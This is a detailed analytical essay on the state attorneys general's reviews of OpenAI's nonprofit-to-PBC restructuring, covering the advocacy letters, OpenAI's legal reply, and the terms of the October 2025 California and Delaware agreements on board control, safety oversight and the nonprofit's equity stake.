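Public Citizen wrote first, on January 9, 2024, when its president, Robert Weissman, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether the state should dissolve the nonprofit. California law lets Bonta seek dissolution when a charity fails to carry out its purposes or is persistently mismanaged. Public Citizen had no inside information and relied on press coverage of the board crisis, in which the directors fired Altman, investors and staff with money at stake objected, and most of the directors responsible then lost their seats.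 These events could mean that the for-profit had taken over or that the board had made a poor decision and backed down, and only internal records could show which was true.

If OpenAI's nonprofit dissolved or converted, Weissman wanted California to treat it as the state had treated Blue Cross of California. In the 1990s that nonprofit health insurer moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, and the state made it give more than $3.2 billion to health foundations. Weissman noted that OpenAI's nonprofit reported only about $18.5 million on its latest tax return and argued that its control of the for-profit was worth vastly more.

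In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to remove the nonprofit's control of the business. In Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, sent about a week later, Weissman put a price on that control:

value of control = control premium × value of the whole company

He wrote that buyers usually pay a premium of 20 to 30 percent for control. Investors then valued OpenAI at about $150 billion, so a 20 percent premium would be about $30 billion.

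The method is crude because a control premium is normally the extra paid for a controlling block of shares, and the nonprofit had control without owning much of the company. The $30 billion could also be too low. The investors had reportedly made their investment conditional on ending the profit caps, so the $150 billion may already have included part of what the nonprofit would be giving up. Weissman wanted separate compensation for the caps.

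He also asked for an independent board of experts to decide when OpenAI had built AGI. He suggested that the technology should then go to the State of California, or that California and the federal government should at least get a free license to it. He conceded that this was unorthodox.

### Two states open reviews

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on October 9, 2024, in response to the news reports, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California's first known letter to OpenAI followed on December 6. In it, deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin asked about the restructuring plan, the transfer of assets out of the nonprofit and their value, CalMatters (2025) reported. Lamerdin cited the clause in the founding certificate that makes the assets "irrevocably dedicated" to the charitable purpose, and asked for an answer by January 8. Bonta's office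 wouldn't tell CalMatters whether it had received one.

Meta, an OpenAI competitor, urged Bonta on December 12 to stop the conversion. According to CalMatters, which cited the Wall Street Journal, Meta warned that other startups would use a charity's tax privileges until they began making money. The warning was self-interested, and OpenAI's tax advantage was probably modest. The nonprofit never had much profit to tax, so the main benefit was the deduction donors could take on about $138 million of gifts.

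OpenAI announced its plan on December 27, 2024. The for-profit would become a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI didn't state outright that the nonprofit would lose control, but the announcement is hard to read any other way. Jennings later said the original proposal would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit's activities. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit's stake might be worth about $30 billion, the same as Weissman's minimum. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calculates that this was between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used.

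At the end of December 2024, Jennings disclosed her review in Elon Musk's federal lawsuit to block the conversion. She did so in an amicus brief, a submission from someone who isn't a party to the case (Law360, *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*, 2025). Musk answered that her interest was welcome but late, and could not protect him and his fellow plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). He also asked both attorneys general for an auction, Business Standard reported. In February 2025, he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman rejected the offer.

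Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former director of the nonprofit, also applied to Bonta to sue in California's name as relators. Musk had already added Bonta as a defendant, according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*, probably because attorneys general are normally parties to lawsuits over charitable assets. Bonta's office rejected the application in a letter served on April 14, 2025, which OpenAI submitted to the judge the next day with its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, for Reuters, reported that the office did not see how the lawsuit served the state's public interest. The state continued its own investigation of OpenAI.

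### The California petition

A few days before that refusal, a coalition with no stake in a rival AI company had asked Bonta to sue. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported that the coalition included more than 50 labor and nonprofit organizations. The signers of the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated April 9, included the heads of the San Francisco Foundation and the California Endowment, which was created through the Blue Cross conversion.

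Their best argument starts with the 2019 restructuring, which moved the nonprofit's staff, research and computing resources into a company with private investors. They wrote that these were charitable assets and that the move was acceptable only because the nonprofit's board controlled the company. They relied on two federal cases about hospitals, *St. David's* and *Redlands*, in which a charity's control over a joint venture with a for-profit partner was central to its tax exemption. If the board's control made the 2019 transfer lawful, OpenAI could not now give up that control and keep the assets in the business.

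The weak point in the petitioners' argument is that a charity may generally sell its assets for a fair price and use the money for its charitable purpose. As a fallback, they argued that any valuation must include the right to control OpenAI and be at least as high as Musk's $97.4 billion bid.

The petitioners also attacked the 2020 change to the purpose clause in the nonprofit's certificate, which now says it seeks to "distribute" its technology instead of open sourcing it. Under California cases such as *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a charity can't move assets given for one charitable purpose to another, even a worthy one. They argued that OpenAI had made the change to profit from its new partnership with Microsoft.

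This argument is weaker because the original clause had left open sourcing largely to the board. The timing is also weaker evidence than the petitioners suggested. Microsoft first invested in 2019, but Ilya Sutskever had already told Musk in a January 2016 email that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI. The email undercuts the claim about Microsoft, but donors who had read only the certificate would not have known about it.

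The petitioners' third complaint was that OpenAI should have reported the 2019 transfer to the attorney general under section 5913 of California's corporations code. That section requires a charity to give 20 days' notice before it disposes of substantially all its assets. OpenAI could reply that the section covers only charities incorporated in California.

The petitioners wrote that the board learned from Twitter about a fuller release of GPT-2, an early language model, but the article they cited is about the launch of ChatGPT.

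They asked Bonta to investigate with forensic accountants, stop the restructuring, and move the charitable assets to nonprofits fully independent of OpenAI.

### The Not For Private Gain letter

The second coalition wanted to keep the existing nonprofit in charge. On April 17, former OpenAI employees, law professors and nonprofit leaders wrote to both attorneys general. Fortune reported that the signers included former employees Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Scott Aaronson. Several signers had also tried to file an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* reports that the judge refused it because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues. She had, however, accepted Delaware's brief.

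Not for Private Gain (2025) based its case on Delaware law, under which a charity's directors owe a special duty to its purpose. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers, even if directors with no conflict of interest approved it. The nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The group argued that no sum of money could serve that purpose as well as control over one of the world's leading AI companies, so the board had no power to sell that control at any price.

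This argument depends on how one reads the 2020 purpose clause, which allows the nonprofit to pursue its purpose by "conducting and/or funding" AI research and never requires it to run an AI company. OpenAI could argue that a charity with tens of billions of dollars to spend on research would satisfy the clause. The group's best reply was that Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that nonprofit control, capped profits and an independent board kept OpenAI focused on its mission. OpenAI had not explained why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later.

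The letter also said that the attorneys general would lose most of their authority over how OpenAI developed AI if control moved to the PBC. They can enforce the duties of a charity's directors, but under Delaware's PBC law only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over the company's public benefit.

The group set out what it thought would happen to six safeguards, and updated the list in May after OpenAI changed its plan.

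| Safeguard | Structure in April 2025 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders have a duty to the purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Caps on investors' profits, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Yes | Rumored no | No |
| Commitment to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
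| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| Promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

"By default" means under Delaware law if OpenAI added no special terms. The group wrote that OpenAI had raised $130.5 million from donors as a nonprofit, which matches the contributions reported on OpenAI's tax returns from 2016 through 2019.

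### The May 2025 change of plan

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The for-profit would still become a PBC, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder, and its profit caps would be removed. OpenAI said the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. The nonprofit's claim to enormous profits would still have some value in that world, though less, because competition would make such profits less likely.

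OpenAI and Delaware gave different accounts of the decision. Altman told employees that OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit, and added, "That will not change." In its later letter to Bonta, OpenAI wrote that the board had decided after "serious deliberation, consultation with civic leaders, and engagement" with both attorneys general. Jennings's office said in October 2025 that OpenAI had first proposed to remove the nonprofit's oversight and had changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

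Both accounts say there were talks, but they differ over who pushed whom. Delaware's is more convincing, because OpenAI had reversed itself and the two offices could have sued to block the deal. When OpenAI spoke of continuity, it was right about where control lay, but it left out that it had spent four months planning to move it. Still, Jennings had a reason to claim credit after a long review. Musk's lawsuit and the April campaigns may also have had some influence.

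Not for Private Gain welcomed the change as possibly a step in the right direction. In a follow-up letter dated May 12, Not for Private Gain (2025) explained why control of a PBC might be worth much less than control of the existing company. The existing company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, while a PBC's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit managed the existing company directly, but a controlling shareholder mostly just elects directors. If the nonprofit fired a director for favoring profit, the replacement would have the same legal duty to balance the two.

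The group added that there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing a PBC's public benefit. The nonprofit, as a large shareholder, could bring such a case, but any directors who sat on both boards would in effect be suing themselves. The group asked the attorneys general to require that the PBC's certificate put the mission first. The final terms in October put the mission first only for safety and security decisions.

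### OpenAI's reply of May 15

OpenAI answered the California petition in a 13-page letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), signed by Ann O'Leary of the law firm Jenner & Block and William Savitt of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. The letter gave Bonta more detail about control than OpenAI had given the public. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. A sale or a change of mission would also require its consent. Days earlier, Not for Private Gain had cited press reports that the power to fire directors was still undecided.

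**The founding purpose.** OpenAI wrote that its founders had adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that the nonprofit had "always" operated exclusively for that purpose. It cited the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles it published in 2018, for this wording. A corporation's "charter" usually means its certificate of incorporation, but OpenAI's 2015 certificate doesn't mention AGI, and the wording was only added in 2020. OpenAI presented the later text as the original, though the founders may well have had AGI in mind from the start. It did not mention the open-source clause or answer the argument about that clause's removal.

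OpenAI told Bonta that in 2019 the nonprofit had exchanged "certain assets" for a capped equity stake of equal value in the for-profit, based on an independent valuation that the board had requested. The nonprofit also kept its right to profits above everyone's caps. If this is right, it is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI gave charitable assets away.

The tax returns aren't enough to confirm this. They are consistent with a stake of some kind, since the nonprofit later reported a small investment interest in the for-profit, but Schedule R for 2020 to 2022 includes neither a valuation nor the size of the stake. By 2023 the stake was reportedly about 2 percent of the company. A fair valuation of the assets should have been far above their probable book value of a few million dollars, which left out most of the research.

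OpenAI described the nonprofit's charitable assets as "principally" its two financial stakes. It left out control, which Weissman and the petitioners thought was the most valuable asset. The omission would have been serious under the December plan, but it made sense under the new one because the nonprofit would keep control and so didn't need payment for it.

The petitioners had complained that nobody told the state about the 2019 transfer. OpenAI replied that it had reported the new structure to Bonta's office, and cited an annual registration renewal dated November 30, 2020. The renewal came more than 20 months after OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, so it can't have served as advance notice.

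The tax returns support OpenAI's argument that it needed more capital. Its lawyers wrote that the board had recognized by 2018 that computing costs threatened the mission. Cloud computing accounted for most of the nonprofit's spending that year and left it with few net assets. The returns can't show that donors would never have given enough, but after three years the nonprofit had received less than a tenth of the $1 billion that its founders had announced.

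OpenAI's lawyers gave a cost for GPT-3 that is very hard to believe. After explaining that the model took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, they wrote that the cost of developing it ran "into the billions of dollars". OpenAI had received about $133 million in donations by the time it released GPT-3 in 2020, and the petitioners put Microsoft's investment up to that point at $1 billion. Even with some money from other investors, OpenAI probably didn't have billions to spend. The lawyers may have been thinking of later models.

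The lawyers also said OpenAI needed to restructure because many potential investors had declined when they could not get ordinary shares, and the investments it had secured depended on near-term changes to its structure. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round. OpenAI had agreed to these conditions before either attorney general had finished reviewing the plan.

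OpenAI wrote that a majority-independent board controlled the enterprise and that it had strengthened its governance since the crisis. The tax returns are consistent with these claims on the points they cover, including the number of independent directors and the new whistleblower policy.

OpenAI also claimed that Microsoft had never funded the nonprofit directly. That may be true of cash, but in its December 2024 post OpenAI had listed at least $50 million in credits and discounts from Microsoft's cloud service among the nonprofit's early support.

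**Tax exemption.** The petitioners argued that the nonprofit had broken federal tax law by letting investors and staff profit from charitable work. They wrote that Microsoft was entitled to 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its investment, and then to 49 percent up to a cap of about $92 billion, while the nonprofit got 2 percent. OpenAI answered that charities often control businesses that benefit others, and cited the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla is a weak comparison, because outside investors don't have a claim on most of its subsidiary's profits. But OpenAI rightly noted that Bonta's office had left questions about tax-exempt status to the IRS when it turned Musk down.

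On May 15, OpenAI told Bonta that it was "just not true" that it proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. This was its sharpest criticism of the petitioners and its least fair. The petitioners had described OpenAI's plan accurately when they wrote on April 9. The plan on OpenAI's website was then for the PBC to "run and control" the business, and OpenAI dropped it before May 15.

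OpenAI declined to argue over whether California or Delaware law governed the dispute, saying it was cooperating with both states' attorneys general. The petitioners had argued that California has the closer connection to the charitable assets, and California cases on charitable trusts were central to their argument.

### The summer and the September letter

The California coalition did not think the new plan settled the matter. In July 2025, Orson Aguilar, who had signed the petition, and Catherine Bracy, who runs the advocacy group TechEquity, published *Why California's attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2025).

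In September OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. That was over three times the figure reported in January and slightly above Musk's bid, and this time the nonprofit would keep control. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen still urged both offices to reject the plan. Weissman had argued since January 2024 that the nonprofit's control existed only on paper, an objection the larger stake didn't address.

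On September 5, 2025, Bonta and Jennings sent OpenAI a joint open letter about the safety of its chatbots, especially for children. They cited the suicide of a young Californian after long conversations with ChatGPT, and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They wrote that whatever safeguards OpenAI had in place had not worked, and they asked for information about its safety precautions and governance. They did not present their own findings about either case. The Californian's parents had filed a lawsuit less than two weeks earlier.

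The letter mattered to the restructuring because Bonta and Jennings linked the two. An attorney general who supervises a charity has no general power to regulate products. But the nonprofit's certificate lists supporting efforts to "safely develop and distribute" AI among its activities, so a dangerous product could be evidence that the charity was neglecting its purpose. California's letter of December 2024 had been about assets and their value, but by September 2025 the two offices were using the same review to press OpenAI on the safety of its products.

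### Who can read what

Most of the critics published their letters, so their arguments against OpenAI are easy to follow. Jennings's amicus brief and California's refusal of Musk's application are in court records, and the two attorneys general released their September letter themselves.

OpenAI's side is harder to document. Its May 15 letter became public because the newsletter Obsolete obtained it, as *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes, and the full text is now online. CalMatters revealed California's December 2024 questions, and the Wall Street Journal revealed Meta's letter.

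The rest of the correspondence remains confidential, including any answer OpenAI gave to California's questions and whatever it sent Delaware during the review. Moelis's financial analysis for Jennings, the full operating agreement of the old for-profit and the 2019 valuation are also unpublished. OpenAI's claim to have given the charity fair value depends on that valuation.

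## October 2025: the Delaware and California agreements

The two state reviews ended within a day of each other. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and OpenAI's nonprofit made a memorandum of understanding (MOU) dated October 27, 2025. The next day Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced a Statement of No Objection, and OpenAI announced that it had completed the recapitalization. Each office agreed not to oppose the deal in return for a list of promises, but neither formally approved it.

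The two lists are nearly the same. The first 21 of the 28 paragraphs in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contain the promises. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that wrote to both offices in April 2025, matched these paragraphs to Delaware's terms in its reviews of the deal, and 19 of the 21 have a counterpart. Only California secured promises about the location of OpenAI's headquarters and the charitable assets held in the state. The table gives the paragraph numbers of the main terms.

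| Term | Delaware | California | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors | 1 | 2 | The nonprofit; both states |
| The company has the nonprofit's mission | 2 | 3 | The nonprofit; both states |
| The company follows the OpenAI Charter | 3 | 4 | Both states |
| The nonprofit must approve six kinds of company decision | 5 | 7 | The nonprofit; both states |
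| Directors weigh only the mission on safety and security | 6 | 8 | The nonprofit; large shareholders; both states |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt releases | 7–9 | 9–11 | The nonprofit; both states |
| The nonprofit gets research, staff and services for free | 11 | 13 | The nonprofit; both states |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year | 12 | 14 | Both states |
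| Most of the company's directors are independent | 13 | 15 | Both states |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | 15 | 17 | Both states |
| OpenAI's leaders meet state officials regularly | 16 | 18 | Both states |
| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice of major changes | 17 | 19 | Both states |
| Both headquarters stay in California | – | 1 | California |

The documents differ more in legal form. Bonta's MOU is a contract signed by both sides, while Jennings's Statement sets out the conditions on which she did not object. The only parties to the MOU are the attorney general and the nonprofit, but most of the promises concern the for-profit. California's contract claim would therefore be against the charity, for failing to make its company comply. Renny Hwang, deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, signed for the charity, although he was employed by the business it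 was agreeing to supervise.

### Control of the company's board

The nonprofit controls OpenAI Group PBC through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. While the nonprofit holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, but this power is not exclusive. According to Not for Private Gain, the company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era* mistakenly reported that the nonprofit would have sole authority to both appoint and remove directors, but in the MOU the word "sole" applies only to appointments.

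Shareholders would find it hard to remove a director the nonprofit wanted to keep, because removal requires two-thirds of the vote. At closing, the nonprofit held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. If the nonprofit voted against removal, about 90 percent of the other shares (66.7 ÷ 74) would have to vote for it, which would be impossible without Microsoft. If a director were removed, the nonprofit would choose the replacement. New share issues could dilute the nonprofit's stake and make removal easier.

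The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of decision:

- changing its governance guidelines
- changing its stated mission
- selling itself or its material assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating most new kinds of stock that can vote for directors
- rewriting its certificate or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the holder of Class N shares

These approval rights are in the company's certificate of incorporation as well as in the agreements with the states. They are among the strongest terms in the deal because Delaware courts can generally set aside a corporate act that violates the certificate.

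All this depends on the nonprofit keeping its Class N shares, and the MOU doesn't prohibit the nonprofit's board from giving them up. Doing so would presumably count as a change of control, which requires notice to the states, and directors who did it carelessly would breach their duty to the charity.

The Class N shares can also serve the people running the business. *Not for Private Gain* cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against Elon Musk's takeover bid. If the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company, the shares would protect them from large investors but do little for the mission.

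The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit and publish the OpenAI Charter as its guide to carrying out that mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to assist a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. An attorney in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was one of the key concessions. But OpenAI did not put it in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the company is legally bound to it mainly through the agreements with the states. A court would also struggle to decide when a rival was close enough to AGI, or careful enough, to trigger the promise.

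### Safety decisions

Directors of a PBC usually balance mission and profit, but OpenAI Group's certificate lets them consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". In its September announcement about the nonprofit's stake, OpenAI had promised that the mission would always guide safety decisions. The certificate is considerably stricter, because a director guided by the mission could still weigh the cost of delaying a product.

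Not for Private Gain considered this rule one of the most important in the deal, but regretted that it doesn't explicitly cover other areas where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. Neither state's list defines "safety and security". Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the coalition's letters, discussed the missing definition in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded a week after the deal. He thought the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could at least argue that it decides for itself what its remit covers.

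Shareholders might also be able to enforce the safety rule. A group with at least 2 percent of the shares can sue on the company's behalf, which meant holding about $10 billion of stock at the $500 billion valuation implied by the nonprofit's stake. Such suits are untested, but Whitmer thought the rule improved shareholders' chances, and he is probably right. Directors accused of balancing profit badly against other interests can nearly always say that they did balance them, but that is no defense if the rule barred them from considering profit at all.

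The SSC, which remains a committee of the nonprofit, oversees how the whole enterprise develops and releases its models. It can require the company to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It is less clear whether the SSC can also stop a model's training, because its oversight covers development but the wording on halting refers only to releases.

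The SSC's power over the company comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the company. The MOU requires that contract to give the SSC "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice", meaning the committee's practice before the recapitalization. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a written consent dated September 15, 2024, which OpenAI hasn't published. OpenAI must promptly give California the contract and any material amendments, but it doesn't have to publish them.

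If the company released a model over the committee's objection, the nonprofit could sue under the contract and the states could sue under their agreements. It would be harder to act against a committee that approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Jennings could argue that its members had breached their duty to the charity, but she would have to prove their motives. Not for Private Gain called on the states to require written reasons at the time of each important decision, but the MOU does not require them.

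The committee's four members at the time of the deal were Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Kolter, the chair, could not sit on the company's board, but could attend all the board's meetings and receive the same information as its directors. The other three sat on both boards. Whitmer thought this was a reasonable team with a very difficult job. He worried that four part-time directors without a staff would not withstand the pressure to release a product worth billions of dollars.

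The promise about young people is much weaker. When he announced the deal, Bonta said his "top priority is, and always will be, protecting our kids" (quoted in Ebrahim 2026). In the MOU, OpenAI agreed only to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others. Almost any measure would satisfy that wording, so a state with a complaint about ChatGPT and children would do better to rely on consumer-protection law.

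### Directors on both boards

At closing, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said on its structure page that this would avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap also makes it harder for the nonprofit to supervise the company, because the directors are mostly supervising themselves.

Both states gave OpenAI one year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. California requires this of "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director". Read literally, that means someone already on the board must give up their company seat. Not for Private Gain instead expressed hope for a new, independent director with relevant expertise. Delaware's summary requires only that two of the nonprofit's directors stay off the company's board, so a new director could fill the second place. Either state could go to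 court if OpenAI missed the deadline, but neither list specifies a penalty.

Whitmer would have preferred almost the reverse arrangement, with about two people on both boards and everyone else on only one. But he noted that overlapping boards are common in groups of companies and have an advantage here, because nonprofit directors who take their duties seriously already know what the company is doing and can overrule its managers without a fight between two boards. The risk is that directors won't always keep the two roles separate.

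The states address this with yearly training for directors who sit on both the charity's and the company's boards, to ensure that their duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests". Outside lawyers and the chief compliance officer, who is an employee of the company, provide the training.

Most of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning that they aren't employees or managers and have no relationship or interest "that could compromise their judgment". This test is stricter than the one on Form 990, but the company's board decides who passes. Obsolete considered the independence of four of the company's eight directors at closing doubtful. Sam Altman was an employee, and Bret Taylor, D'Angelo and the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or could gain from its growth. If all four failed the test, only half the board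 would be independent, which is short of the required majority.

Whitmer thought the states had probably treated these ties as ordinary conflicts of interest, which a board handles through disclosure and by keeping the affected director out of the vote. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone stepped aside from the recapitalization vote, only that the nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously.

### Research, staff and services

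The company must give the nonprofit whatever research, technology, staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. Delaware's summary also lists access to the company's advanced research and employees as a commitment.

On paper, this is one of the most generous terms for the charity. Whitmer pointed out that the SSC could use it to request the company's staff, models and computing power for its own reviews. However, the MOU requires that arrangements for sharing research and intellectual property preserve their value, which gives the company an argument for limiting access. The nonprofit also has to ask for the help, so if nobody on its board requests staff for the SSC, the company hasn't obviously broken any promise.

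### Notice, meetings and the promise to stay

The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company or in its mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware gets the same notice, except for a headquarters move. If a notice to California leaves out material facts, it doesn't count as filed. Bonta's office can hire experts to review the change, and the nonprofit must pay the reasonable cost.

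The states can't veto a proposed change, so an attorney general who objects has 21 days to persuade OpenAI or prepare a lawsuit. Fewer decisions require this notice than require the nonprofit's approval. For example, a sale of important assets that left control of the company unchanged would need the nonprofit's consent, but apparently not 21 days' notice to the states. Changes to the SSC's authority require advance notice to California, but the MOU sets no minimum notice period.

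Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California officials twice a year, and the company's senior people must be available four times a year, or more often if needed. The Delaware agreement has a matching term. OpenAI must also agree on an agenda beforehand and provide timely information about its operations and progress toward its mission. Whitmer regarded the meetings as a minimum, since OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a regulator who asked for more. The meetings could matter a great deal, because before 2024 neither attorney general's office had shown much sign of watching OpenAI closely.

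The company must also publish a report at least once a year demonstrating progress toward its mission. This goes beyond Delaware law, which doesn't normally require a PBC to report to the public. But the MOU sets no standard for the contents, so OpenAI could meet the requirement with a largely promotional report.

OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters in California, but the promise is "subject to" the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and both boards' duties under Delaware law. A board that concluded the mission required a move could therefore argue that it was free to leave after giving notice.

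The promise followed a dispute about whether OpenAI had used its location as a threat. On the day of the deal, Altman wrote that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. Obsolete contrasted this with a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had privately discussed leaving if the restructuring failed. Both could be true, since executives can discuss a move without raising it with the attorney general. The MOU's introduction credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit to California, which gives some idea of what was at stake for the state. Neither bears on whether a charity got fair value for its assets.

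### What happens if OpenAI breaks a promise

The MOU specifies no penalties or automatic consequences for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where a judge could order OpenAI to do what it had promised. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Bonta kept all his other powers, including the power to sue under California's charity law.

Jennings's position is slightly different because her document is not a mutual contract, but Whitmer thought Jennings could still sue for a breach of it. Even if a court disagreed, Jennings could sue the nonprofit's directors in Delaware for failing in their duty to the mission, and a broken promise to the state would be good evidence. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

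In the California agreement, Bonta's promise not to object also depends on what OpenAI told the state. It holds only if that information was true, OpenAI left out nothing material, and nothing important has changed. A serious false statement would free him to object, but a minor one, such as the claim by OpenAI's lawyers that GPT-3 cost billions of dollars, probably would not.

The right to object became much weaker in practice once the deal closed, because OpenAI had by then issued new shares to Microsoft, employees and other investors, and a court would hesitate to take them back. The states' realistic remedy is an order about OpenAI's future conduct. The charity exists for the public's benefit, but members of the public are not parties to either document and can't sue to enforce it.

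### The 26 percent stake and the warrant

After the recapitalization, the nonprofit held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the company's latest valuation. Ebrahim notes that the dollar value is an estimate because OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to get more shares later if the share price rises enough.

On its structure page, OpenAI says the nonprofit will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above a set level when the warrant expires, the more shares the nonprofit gets. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year, which is fast for such a large company but not unheard of. At ten times the share price, OpenAI would be worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

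OpenAI didn't say how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders couldn't value it. Obsolete cites a report by the news site The Information that the nonprofit might receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached $5 trillion. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description if the nonprofit must pay the tenfold price for the shares, because an ordinary warrant is worth little when the share price has only just reached the price at which its holder can buy. The nonprofit's purchase price may be lower than the price that triggers the right, or the formula may be unusual. The nonprofit held $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025, which suggests that the warrant has substantial value.

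Not for Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would reward the nonprofit for favoring speed when caution might be better for the public. If only the price at the end of the 15 years counts, as OpenAI's page implies, early growth would not add to the warrant's value unless it lasted. But the nonprofit would still have a financial reason to want the company to become very valuable, as it already does with its ordinary shares.

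### How the states judged it fair

The Delaware Department of Justice listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit as one of the three aims of its review. As Whitmer understood it, Jennings did not object because her advisers, the investment bank Moelis, found the terms fair. OpenAI says the nonprofit's board also had independent financial advisers.

California's wording is more cautious. In the MOU, Bonta relied on OpenAI's representations, including that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. In business deals, a phrase like this usually means the price is within a reasonable range, not that the seller got the best price available. Bonta's office had its own advisers, but the MOU doesn't contain a valuation or an independent finding that the price was fair.

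In exchange for its shares, the nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the profit caps. The total of the caps was never public, but Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine once estimated it at about $272 billion. Using that figure and leaving out the nonprofit's small investment interest, one can roughly compare the old claim with 26 percent of everything paid out.

| Total paid out to all owners over time | Nonprofit's old claim | Nonprofit's new claim |
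|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus any gain on the warrant |

So the nonprofit gains if OpenAI is moderately successful and loses heavily if it becomes one of the most profitable companies ever. The turning point depends on the total of the caps, which was probably higher than Levine estimated because OpenAI raised more money afterward. Caps totaling $1 trillion would move the turning point to about $1.35 trillion. New investors will also dilute the nonprofit's 26 percent stake.

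Levine's figure comes from *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and perhaps more than $500 billion. His estimate is more a judgment about probabilities than a calculation, based on the assumption that most of the money OpenAI might make comes in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. Someone who thinks such futures are unlikely could regard a 26 percent stake as a good exchange for a claim that might never have paid anything.

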